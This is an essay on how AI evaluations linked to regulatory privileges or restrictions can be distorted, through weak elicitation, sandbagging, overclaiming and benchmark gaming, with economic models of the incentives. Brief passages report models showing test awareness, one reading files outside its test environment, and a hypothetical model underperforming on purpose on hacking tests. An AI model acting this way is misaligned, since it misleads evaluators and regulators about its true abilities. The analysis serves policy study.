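# AI evaluations that unlock privileges and AI evaluations that trigger restrictions: how each kind is gamed

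## What AI evaluations measure and how their results can be distorted

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or solving a research problem in mathematics. Developers, the companies that build AI models, run these tests before and after they release a model, and companies and governments have begun to attach consequences to the results. A result may require a developer to add safeguards or delay a release, or it may bring the developer a benefit such as a government contract or faster approval. Either way, the developer has a stake in the score and usually has a good deal of control over how it comes about.

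What a model can do is separate from what it tends to do. A model that can break into a computer network may never try to, and finding out whether it would requires a different kind of test, which has its own problems. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested the tendencies of Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often expressed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence of how the model really behaves, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The discussion here is mostly about tests of what a model can do.

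### Tests, testers and thresholds

Many capability evaluations are benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and scoring measures that researchers take to represent some task or ability. Other evaluations include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, and cyber ranges, in which the model attacks a simulated computer network and earns credit for each stage it completes.

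The developer is normally the first to test a model and knows it best, but it may also bring in outsiders. Anthropic reported that its own monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, and that an external testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. The contents of Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that Anthropic's later report on Mythos 5.2 covers an assessment by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, as well as the company's own tests. Government institutes are the other main group of testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested two versions of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges from start to finish. Anthropic supplied the model, so even a state tester may depend on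 the developer for access to what it tests.

A threshold is a test result, or a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training, at which a stated consequence begins. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers apply thresholds. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler substitutes for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes an action chosen beforehand, such as withholding the model or halting training until the risk has been dealt with. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, suggests that regulators could use "red lines", capability levels at which development must stop, and "yellow lines", past which it may continue only with extreme caution. Thresholds also exist in law. Under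 the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

Most of the trouble sits in the phrase "try to get the model to do them", because people can try more or less hard.

### Elicitation: how effort changes a score

Elicitation is drawing out a model's best performance on a test. Evaluators can write better instructions, give the model tools, let it try again, or fine-tune it by training it a little further on examples of the task.

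Giving the same model tools can raise its score. On a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could also search the web and run code, according to an online copy of Anthropic's results, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

Repeated attempts can matter more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 questions from the same benchmark and let them submit answers repeatedly. Counting a model's best answer instead of its first raised the average score by 17.3 percentage points, a factor of 1.71. In half of the runs, the model was told after each try whether it was right, and the gain was 25.2 points; without that feedback, it was 9.3. People using a model for real work seldom have an answer key,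 and even the lower figure credits a model for a correct answer that it later abandoned. The higher figure is realistic in some settings, such as hacking, where the attacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked.

The same researchers varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could read and write while working on a problem. Raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. This gain overlaps with the gain from repeated attempts, since each attempt uses tokens, so the two can't be added together. But on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large limit added only 0.3 points. Where large limits did help, newer models tended to benefit more, so a test with a modest fixed limit is likely to understate the newest models' abilities the most.

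A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it plan, call tools and check its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of everyday assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder tasks. The gap shrinks to 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures, and part of the gap may be due to the simplest scaffold having a different set of tools. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder tasks the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from a better scaffold.

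A score is therefore hard to interpret without an account of how the model's abilities were elicited. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, describes a statement about what a model can do, made without that account, as only "a claim about a testing configuration".

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested in a way that didn't bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that an evaluation can show that a model is at least this capable, but not that it is at most this capable. A low score can be badly misleading even when nobody has hidden anything. The paper gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which first succeeded in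 5% of cases on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it succeeded in 71% of cases on a single attempt and in all of them with several attempts.

A high score is good evidence of ability only if the model got it fairly, without having seen the answers. Even then, it shows ability only on the tested tasks, and real tasks may differ.

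A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the testers can show how hard they tried to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might manage this if they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. The two researchers think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of that standard. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how a score changes as the model is given more computing power. A score that stops rising is better evidence of a real limit than a single low score, although a cap on the number of steps or a poor scaffold can also stop it from rising.

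Trying hard to get a model's best performance takes money and skilled work. METR treats its published figures for how long a task AI models can complete as lower bounds. According to Starace, METR's staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. To interpret a low score, an outsider needs to know how much effort went into the test, and when a developer tests its own model, the developer holds that information.

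### Sandbagging, overclaiming and benchmark gaming

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Either the developer or the model can be responsible, and the two cases are quite different.

A developer can deceive a regulator by sandbagging. For example, it could learn which chemistry questions the regulator will ask and train its model to get those wrong while leaving the rest of the model's chemistry knowledge intact. Experiments have shown that models can be made to underperform on chosen tests. A model can also sandbag on its own. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a test of its hacking skills and does badly on purpose, so its developer is deceived too and settles for weaker security than it needs. Rewards and penalties for companies directly affect sandbagging by developers. They affect sandbagging by models only through how hard companies look for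 it, and a company that benefits from a low score has little reason to look.

Under this definition, sandbagging must be deliberate. A developer that runs a test only once, without tools and on a small budget, is sandbagging if it does so to get a low score, but not if it was short of time. The published score is the same in both cases, which makes sandbagging hard to prove.

Overclaiming means stating or implying more capability, safety or security than the evidence supports, even if the score itself may have been obtained honestly. For example, a developer might advertise that its model can build working applications because it scored 90% on a programming benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such a score does not imply that ability. Developers can also overclaim safety. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general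 capability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

Benchmark gaming is raising a test score without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. The simplest way is to train a model on the test's own questions and answers. This can also happen by accident, when the questions are on the internet and end up in the training data, and the score is then just as misleading. As a precaution, FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, keeps its problems unpublished. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked known sites that discuss the questions, had another model read the transcripts, and marked as wrong any answer that had come from such a source. Gaming is still common enough that the *Singapore Consensus* includes it in the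 normal life of a benchmark, after researchers improve on the benchmark and before models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart.

Elicitation and gaming both raise scores, and the line between them is not always clear. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. If the money bought more attempts and longer reasoning, the model really could solve the puzzles at that price, and a regulator worried about a rich attacker would want to know that. Showing customers the score without the price would be overclaiming, because it would mislead them.

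### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often cite two sayings from the 1970s when a measurement has consequences attached to it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

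Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both predict that AI evaluations will become less trustworthy as more comes to depend on them, but neither predicts whether the scores will be too high or too low. With exam results or sales targets, everybody wants a high number, but an AI developer may want a low one. Suppose an evaluation tests how well a model finds flaws in software. If a score above some threshold delays release by six months, the developer gains by landing just below it. If the same score qualifies the model for a contract to defend government networks, the developer gains by landing just above it. Predicting whether a developer will be tempted to understate or oversell its model therefore requires knowing what happens to the developer on each side of the threshold.

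## How a threshold that grants a privilege differs from one that imposes a restriction

One way to tell a privilege from a restriction is to ask what the developer may do if nobody ever tests its model.

Crossing a restriction threshold brings extra safeguards, reporting, delay or a ban. None of these apply to an untested model, and its developer may carry on as before until someone shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Showing this is usually the job of a regulator, or of the developer's own safety staff if the company set the threshold itself.

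Crossing a privilege threshold gives the developer an advantage it would otherwise lack, such as eligibility for contracts, early access, faster approval or legal protection. An untested model gets nothing extra, and the developer has to show that it qualifies. For both privilege and restriction thresholds, "crossing" means getting the result that triggers the consequence, whether that is a high score or a low one.

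The burden of proof matters most when a result is unclear. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100, with a margin of error of 15 points either way, and the threshold is 50. The model's true level could be anywhere from 45 to 75, so neither a regulator nor the developer can show that it is over the threshold, and neither a restriction nor a privilege applies. If more testing narrowed the range to between 55 and 65, the restriction or the privilege would apply. A developer seeking a privilege therefore has a reason to pay for thorough testing, while a developer avoiding a restriction has a reason to leave the result uncertain. Weak elicitation also helps the second developer because it tends to lower the score.

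### Which privileges exist in late 2026

The clearest official privilege in use for AI is a faster security check. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for use by federal agencies, began prioritising some AI chat services on 18 August 2025. To qualify under FedRAMP's criteria (2025), a service must have the access controls that large organisations need and must keep each customer's data separate. At least five major agencies must want it, or the government's council of chief information officers must recommend it. It must also be on sale through a government-wide purchasing schedule and be able to pass a streamlined security authorisation within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

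The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP and does much of the government's buying, values this priority highly. Its deputy head said the streamlined process takes a few weeks instead of months (GSA, 2025). Under an older version of the scheme, services with priority would only start the process sooner, then go through the normal authorisation (GSA, 2024). None of the 2025 criteria concerns how capable the model is.

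Eligibility for contracts also depends on accepting the government's terms. GSA issued new terms for buying AI in October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies could use the terms immediately, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave 19 October as their effective date. By then, GSA had made some changes that industry groups wanted.

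Under the March draft of those terms, companies already on GSA's main purchasing schedule would have had 60 days to accept or lose their place, according to the law firm Baker Botts. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the government could also have run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, to check that a system's outputs were unbiased, trustworthy and safe. Sellers would have had little to gain from those tests, since they would already have had their contracts.

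A test before the sale would be closer to a pure privilege threshold. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (a US policy research group), proposes such a test for the Department of Defense. Vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before the department awarded a contract, and purchasing officers would learn how to use the results in their decisions. According to the memo, the department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

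Draft bills in Congress would protect AI developers from state laws without requiring their models to pass a test. A House draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but it adds a restriction by letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A privilege threshold would make protection depend on a test result, for example through a safe harbour that shields a developer from some penalties if its model passes.

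In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for these sandboxes and protects participants from its fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. A company gets in by applying with a suitable project, so here too it has no score to inflate.

Existing privileges therefore depend mostly on security, paperwork and demand from agencies. None of these schemes rewards a developer with a contract or faster approval for its model's good results on a capability evaluation.

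### Why the preferred score depends on what the test measures

Whether a developer will want to raise or lower the result depends on the property the test measures as well as on whether the threshold grants a privilege or imposes a restriction. The examples in this grid are hypothetical.

| What the test measures | Restriction | Privilege |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | A developer must delay any model that can break into well-defended networks. It prefers a low score. | A developer can bid for a defence contract if its model finds enough software flaws. It prefers a high score. |
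| **Safety and security** | A developer may not release a model that too often helps attackers. It prefers to look safe. | A developer gets faster approval if its model rarely helps attackers. It prefers to look safe. |

Replacing a restriction with a privilege reverses the result a developer wants from a capability test, but a developer wants to do well on a safety or security test in either case. If models that test as safe get faster approval, a developer has a reason to hide dangerous behaviour, just as it has a reason to hide a dangerous capability that would lead to a ban. It might train its model to refuse the kinds of request in the test and do little about others. So a government can't stop developers from hiding problems merely by turning penalties into rewards.

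In the grid, capability privileges go to models that score high, but some privileges could go to models that score low. A regulator might offer a shorter review to any model that can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. This is a privilege because an untested model would get the full review, but the developer would want its model to do badly on the biology questions.

A high score, for instance in finding software flaws, can also bring both a privilege and a restriction. Executive Order 14409, a US order of June 2026, attaches both to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Whether the developer wants a high score then depends on which consequence matters more to it.

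### Licences, common benefits and vetted users

A licence could be a privilege to operate or a ban with exceptions. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes one for AI: a certificate that would serve as a "license to operate" for a particular system in a particular setting, such as a hospital. Assessors would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and the quality of its records (T). The system would pass if

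min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ stands for the minimum that the jurisdiction sets for that use. Every score has to reach its minimum, so a system with excellent records and poor human control would fail. (Saparning defines R as the likelihood and severity of harm, so that scale would have to run backwards for a high score to be good.)

This licence is a privilege threshold in how it treats untested systems. Nobody may operate a system without the certificate, and missing evidence leads to refusal or human review. Where people's safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the minimum, so remaining doubt counts against the applicant. But a licence leaves the developer less choice than other privileges do. A company that doesn't seek faster approval can still sell its product, but without a licence it can't sell the product at all. A licence therefore puts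 the burden of proof on the developer, as other privileges do, but its test is as hard to avoid as one for a compulsory restriction.

A privilege can also lose its value as more companies obtain it. An early draft of FedRAMP's priority scheme would have considered no more than three types of technology at a time and paused priority for a type once three services had won authorisation, because with too many "the process may lose the benefits of prioritization". Under the looser final version in 2024, GSA expected to give priority to as many as twelve AI services at first, and could raise the number if agencies wanted more.

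Suppose every large AI company had such an approval and agencies stopped considering products without it. Approval would still be a privilege by the definition, because a newcomer would start without it. But it would no longer help the established companies get ahead, and they would mainly worry about losing it. Buyers call this kind of pass-or-fail condition a floor. Under the March draft of GSA's contract terms, companies already on the schedule would likewise have stood to lose their place, while a new applicant would have stood to gain one.

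In other cases, the privilege goes to someone other than the developer, and the same arrangement may restrict the developer. Under Executive Order 14409, "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can get early access to the most advanced models. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. This restricted OpenAI because it could not yet sell the models to anyone else.

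The test for vetted organisations is also different, because the government is judging them and not their models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and calls on the US standards agency to publish some. Until the agency does, an organisation can't tailor its application to known criteria, but it may try to win over the officials who choose.

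### Whether a withheld privilege is just a restriction

One objection is that the distinction between granting a privilege and imposing a restriction is only a matter of wording. Suppose passing a test is worth $100 million to a developer. The government could describe the money as a contract it awards to companies that pass, or as business it denies to companies that fail. Either way, the difference between passing and failing is $100 million, so the temptation to cheat is the same.

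US policy in 2026 partly supports this objection. On paper, Executive Order 14409 makes cooperation voluntary. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order disclaims "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and an article in Just Security argues that a compulsory system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. But later in June the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them temporarily from public access.

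Commentators with very different politics concluded that the framework was not really voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only", and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes it as de facto licensing. TechTarget questioned whether the review would be voluntary in practice for companies that bid for government contracts.

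The objection holds for a test that no developer can avoid. If the stakes and the preferred score are the same, a company that cares only about money has the same reason to distort the result, whether the government calls the consequence a privilege or a restriction.

Developers can avoid many tests, and which ones volunteer depends on whether the test grants a privilege or imposes a restriction. A developer that expects to miss out on a privilege can stay away and keep everything it already had, so those that volunteer expect to pass, honestly or not. A restriction gives developers no such reason to volunteer, and those with the most dangerous models have the most to lose from being tested. A government that relied on volunteers would therefore see developers confident of passing if it offered a privilege, and mostly harmless models if it threatened a restriction. To see the dangerous models,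 it would have to make testing compulsory or find some other way to discourage refusal.

Whether a scheme offers a privilege therefore depends on what happens to a company that refuses. In May 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. The companies agreed to the testing, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that AI labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". To the extent that a company volunteers because it fears something worse, it is responding to the threat of a restriction.

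### An experiment with bonuses paid in advance

The objection also assumes that people respond the same way to losing $100 as to missing out on it. Psychologists have long argued that losses weigh more heavily, which is known as loss aversion. In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on teachers in nine schools in Chicago Heights, a poor district in Illinois, over two school years from 2010 to 2012.

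The researchers randomly divided the teachers who had signed up into groups. Some could earn a bonus of up to $8,000 at the end of the year, depending on how much their pupils improved. Others received $4,000 near the start of the year, then had to pay back some or all of it if their pupils' results were below average, or received up to $4,000 more if the results were above average. Teachers with the same results ended the year with the same amount under either scheme. A control group gave the same tests but got no bonus.

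To work out the bonuses, the researchers compared each pupil's improvement with that of nine pupils in other schools who had started at a similar level, so teachers did not compete with colleagues in their own school. They paid each teacher $80 per percentile of the pupils' average ranking. Within each set, some teachers earned a bonus based on their own pupils' results and others on the combined results of two classes, which made little difference.

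The table shows how much better pupils did in mathematics than pupils in the control group. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. For comparison, other research suggests that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises mathematics scores by 0.15 to 0.24 in a year.

| When teachers got the money | Rewarded test, first year | Rewarded test, second year | Rewarded test, both years | State test without bonuses, both years |
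|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In advance, with repayment | 0.234 | 0.021 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Afterwards | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.051 | −0.032 |

The evidence for loss aversion is mixed. In the first year, paying bonuses in advance had more than twice the effect of paying them afterwards, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time if the timing made no difference. In the second year, neither kind of bonus had a measurable effect. Over both years, the difference on the rewarded test could easily be due to chance, although the difference on the state test was statistically significant.

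The second year is hard to interpret because the teachers' union had been promised that every teacher who took part in both years would be offered a bonus in at least one of them. Teachers therefore moved between groups, which left no lasting control group. Fryer and colleagues could not rule out that the first-year effect would fail to replicate. They also acknowledge that paying teachers up front may have worked by convincing them that the bonuses were real. Other studies of loss aversion at work have had mixed results.

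Even so, the experiment is some evidence against the claim that only the amount of money matters. An AI developer might also react more strongly to losing an advantage than to being refused one, for example if a government threatened to cancel an existing contract. But this extrapolates a long way from the experiment, because a teacher may hate writing a cheque for $2,000, while a company's finance department may treat losing a contract the same as never winning it.

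About 90% of eligible teachers volunteered for the experiment, but they signed up before they knew which group they would join, so the figure can't show whether the threat of repayment would have put them off. A later study of community-college instructors, which Fryer and colleagues cite, offers more direct evidence. The instructors at first preferred a bonus paid afterwards, but after a semester with the repayment scheme they were nearly indifferent.

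The experiment measured pupils' achievement, not gaming directly, and the researchers supervised the end-of-year tests to discourage cheating. They argue that gaming can't explain the main result, because pupils whose teachers got the money in advance did almost as well on the state test, for which the experiment paid nothing. This suggests that the teachers put in useful effort. But every teacher earned more when pupils scored higher, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they profit from a low score.

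## A simple model of when a developer distorts a score

A developer will distort a score only if the result is worth the effort. The simple arithmetic below illustrates how far different developers might go. It is not a forecast, because the figures are invented and it leaves out a great deal.

Let c be an AI model's true capability, the score it would get if testers drew out its best performance. A restriction or privilege takes effect at a threshold score T. The stake, V, is how much the restriction would cost the developer or how much the privilege would be worth to it. Lowering the model's score costs the developer d per point, and raising it without improving the model costs u per point. These costs include engineers' time and sales lost because of a poor published score.

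Under a restriction, a developer at or above T has to lower its score by just over c − T points to avoid the restriction, which costs about d(c − T). This is worthwhile if the cost is less than V, so developers with c from T up to T + V/d understate their capability. Above that range, hiding capability costs more than the restriction does. Developers below T have no reason to understate their capability because the restriction doesn't apply to them.

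When a score of T unlocks a privilege, a developer with c below T has to add T − c points to qualify, at a cost of u(T − c). Developers therefore overstate their scores when c is between T − V/u and T. Those with a lower c don't try to qualify, and those with a higher c qualify honestly.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and the stake is 10. Lowering a score costs 1 per point and raising it costs 4. A developer would then understate scores that are up to 10 points above the threshold, but overstate only those that are up to 2.5 points below it. The second row of the table swaps the two costs.

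| Cost per point | Restriction at 50: who understates | Privilege at 50: who overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering costs 1, raising costs 4 | True capability from 50 to 60 | True capability from 47.5 to 50 |
| Lowering costs 4, raising costs 1 | True capability from 50 to 52.5 | True capability from 40 to 50 |

If developers are spread evenly along the scale, then in the first row four times as many distort their scores under the restriction as under the privilege. They also distort them by more, an average of 5 points against 1.25, so the total distortion is sixteen times as large. The pattern is the opposite in the second row.

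Both rows are plausible. Raising a score is hard when the questions are secret, because the developer can't train its AI model on them, but it may take very little effort when they are public. Lowering a score is easy if a half-hearted test is enough, but it hurts the developer if the same score appears in its advertising. Whether restrictions corrupt tests more than privileges do therefore depends on the test.

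Either kind of distortion would show up in the distribution of scores. With the costs in the first row, no developer facing the restriction would score between 50 and 60, and unusually many would score just under 50. But there are so few leading AI developers that a gap like this could easily be due to chance.

The arithmetic also assumes that an honest score costs nothing. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a theoretical paper on falsified scores, makes the same assumption and lets the cost of any other score depend partly on a person's skill at gaming. For AI, an honest score can cost more than a distorted one, because elicitation takes skilled work. Suppose a quick test scores an AI model 15 points below its true capability. With a restriction at 50, a developer whose model has a true capability below 65 escapes without spending anything, and one willing to spend up to 10 on lowering the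 score can escape with a model as high as 75. With a privilege at 50, a developer whose model has a true capability of 60 scores only 45 on the quick test and must pay for better elicitation to get the privilege.

### Adding a penalty for getting caught

Now suppose there is a chance p that someone catches the distortion. The developer then gains nothing from it and pays a fine F. Its expected gain falls from V to

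(1 − p)V − pF,

and dividing this by d or u gives the new range. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught and a fine of 10, the expected gain is 5, so both ranges halve. To stop distortion altogether, the fine would have to be at least 30. If the chance of getting caught were only one in twenty, it would have to be 190.

Understating is probably harder to catch. Customers will notice if a product can't do what its score led them to expect. If an AI model turns out to be more capable than its developer reported, the developer can say that users found a better way to prompt it, which may be true. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 40% for overstating and 5% for understating, with a fine of 10 for each. With the costs in the second row of the table, a developer now overstates only if its true score is within 2 points below the threshold, down from 10, and understates only if it is within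 2.25 points above, down from 2.5. Privileges therefore no longer distort scores over a wider range than restrictions do, even though training on public questions is still an easy way to raise a score.

A fixed fine is the same for small and large lies, although large ones are usually easier to spot. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses an agent that reports a probability and wins approval if the report reaches a threshold. The agent's penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so doubling the exaggeration quadruples the penalty. With such a penalty, quadrupling the stake only doubles the distance below the threshold from which the agent still gains by lying, whereas in the simpler model above it would quadruple that distance.

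A second tester may also help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, under some conditions, when hiding or falsifying information is costly, each informed party reveals more if the others do. A government institute that tests thoroughly could therefore make the developer's own report more honest.

### When strong developers come forward by themselves

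Under some conditions, buyers can learn the truth without fining sellers for silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be silent or vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller claims that there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

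The same reasoning applies to AI developers that want a high score. Suppose four developers have true capabilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a buyer pays according to expected capability. If all four stay silent, the buyer expects the average, 50, so the strongest developer gains by proving that it has 80. The average of the other three is 40, so the developer with 60 gains by proving its capability too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 does the same. The weakest gains nothing by disclosing, but the buyer can infer its capability from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

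Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. As long as the buyer takes every report seriously and thinks about the salesman's motives, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

A privilege for high scores could therefore lead strong developers to come forward, provided that nobody can fake a high score. It would also reveal something about the developers that didn't come forward. Stahl and Strausz (2017) make the related point that when sellers arrange certification, buyers can draw conclusions even from a missing certificate, whereas buyers who arrange certification use it to inspect the product. AI companies already have a reason to publish good results, since these help them market their products as more capable than their competitors',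 as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out.

But the conditions are hard to meet. Milgrom's buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which an AI customer usually can't. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers whether they ran a test on earlier versions of the AI model and left out the results, which suggests that readers can't otherwise tell. Customers also can't be sure that a published score belongs to the product they are buying. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't verify that a company was serving the same AI model it had evaluated.

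A developer may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes a line of research in which some sellers have no information to disclose. Sellers with bad news can hide among them, so buyers can't treat every silent seller as the worst. Similarly, outsiders can't distinguish an AI developer that hasn't run a test from one that ran it and disliked the result.

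Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst one shown. This is probably a fair way to read the benchmark results in an AI company's launch announcement.

### Why this fails when high scores bring penalties

If a high score brings a restriction, developers with strong models want to hide their capabilities. In principle, disclosure by the others could expose them. A developer with a harmless AI model would prove it harmless, the developer with the next weakest model would follow, and regulators would conclude that any developer that stayed silent had a dangerous one.

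The weak developers have no convincing proof, since a low score can't rule out a hidden ability. To adapt Grossman's example, suppose the government taxes apples and a seller can take some out of the box before the inspector counts them. If the inspector counts six, that proves the seller has at least six, but a seller with sixty could have shown the same six.

A regulator could get every developer to take the test by treating untested AI models as dangerous, but this wouldn't solve the problem. Developers of strong models could still submit low scores, which would look like the honest low scores of weak models.

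Krähmer and Strausz (2024) help explain the difference in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*. They study what happens when a buyer doesn't know a supplier's costs and the supplier can lie about them in only one direction. Suppose the supplier's cost is either $6 or $8 per unit, and the buyer plans to order 80 units from a supplier that claims $8 and to cover its claimed costs. A $6 supplier could then claim $8 and make $2 on each unit, or $160 in total. To get the truth, the buyer has to either pay the $6 supplier $160 above its costs for reporting honestly, or reduce the temptation to lie by ordering less from any supplier that claims $8. Economists call the payment above cost an information rent.

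If the supplier can only exaggerate its costs, the buyer usually does no better than if the supplier could also understate them, because the supplier wouldn't want to understate them anyway. This holds, for instance, whenever it is efficient to order less from a costlier supplier and every supplier has equally good alternatives to the deal. If the supplier can only understate its costs, the buyer can order the efficient amount and pay no information rent, because no supplier gains by pretending to be cheaper than it is.

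Suppose that AI developers can hide ability but can't fake it. Under a capability privilege, developers want a high score, so they have no reason to hide ability, and the government gets an accurate result without having to guard against distortion. Under a restriction, they want a low score and can get one by hiding ability, so a test that is impossible to fake upwards gives the regulator no protection. If developers can also train on the test's questions, they can inflate their scores, and the privilege loses its advantage.

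AI regulation may be harder than this comparison suggests. The buyer in Krähmer and Strausz's model can adjust both price and quantity to make honesty worthwhile. A regulator that can only choose whether to impose a restriction has fewer ways to do this, and it would be odd to pay companies for admitting that their AI models are dangerous.

### When one result brings both a benefit and a burden

When a high score brings both a privilege and a restriction, the developer has reasons to distort its score both upward and downward. Economists call these countervailing incentives. *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) coined the term and studied a regulated firm whose fixed costs are higher when its cost per unit is lower, for example because it has bought better machinery.

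Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, work through a version with two types of firm. Suppose, using invented figures, that one type makes each unit for $6 and the other for $8, and that the $6 firm also spends D dollars on machinery. The regulator orders 100 units from a firm that claims $6 and 80 from one that claims $8, and pays all the costs that a firm of the claimed type would have. If the $6 firm pretends to be the $8 firm, it gains $2 on each of 80 units but gets nothing for its machinery, so its net gain is 160 − D. If the $8 firm pretends to be the $6 firm, it is paid for machinery it doesn't have but loses $2 on each of 100 units, so its net gain is D − 200.

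When D is between $160 and $200, neither firm gains by lying, and the regulator gets the truth without paying extra. The $6 firm lies when D is $100, and the $8 firm lies when D is $250. The two incentives therefore have to be close, but not identical.

Keeping firms honest is harder when there are many types, because balancing the incentives for one type leaves others with a reason to lie. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, say that incentives are countervailing when a firm's type determines whether it wants to overstate or understate that type. They show that this happens exactly when the incentives to overstate and understate balance for some type in the middle of the range. In Lewis and Sappington's case, firms on one side of that point want to exaggerate their unit costs and firms on the other side want to understate them.

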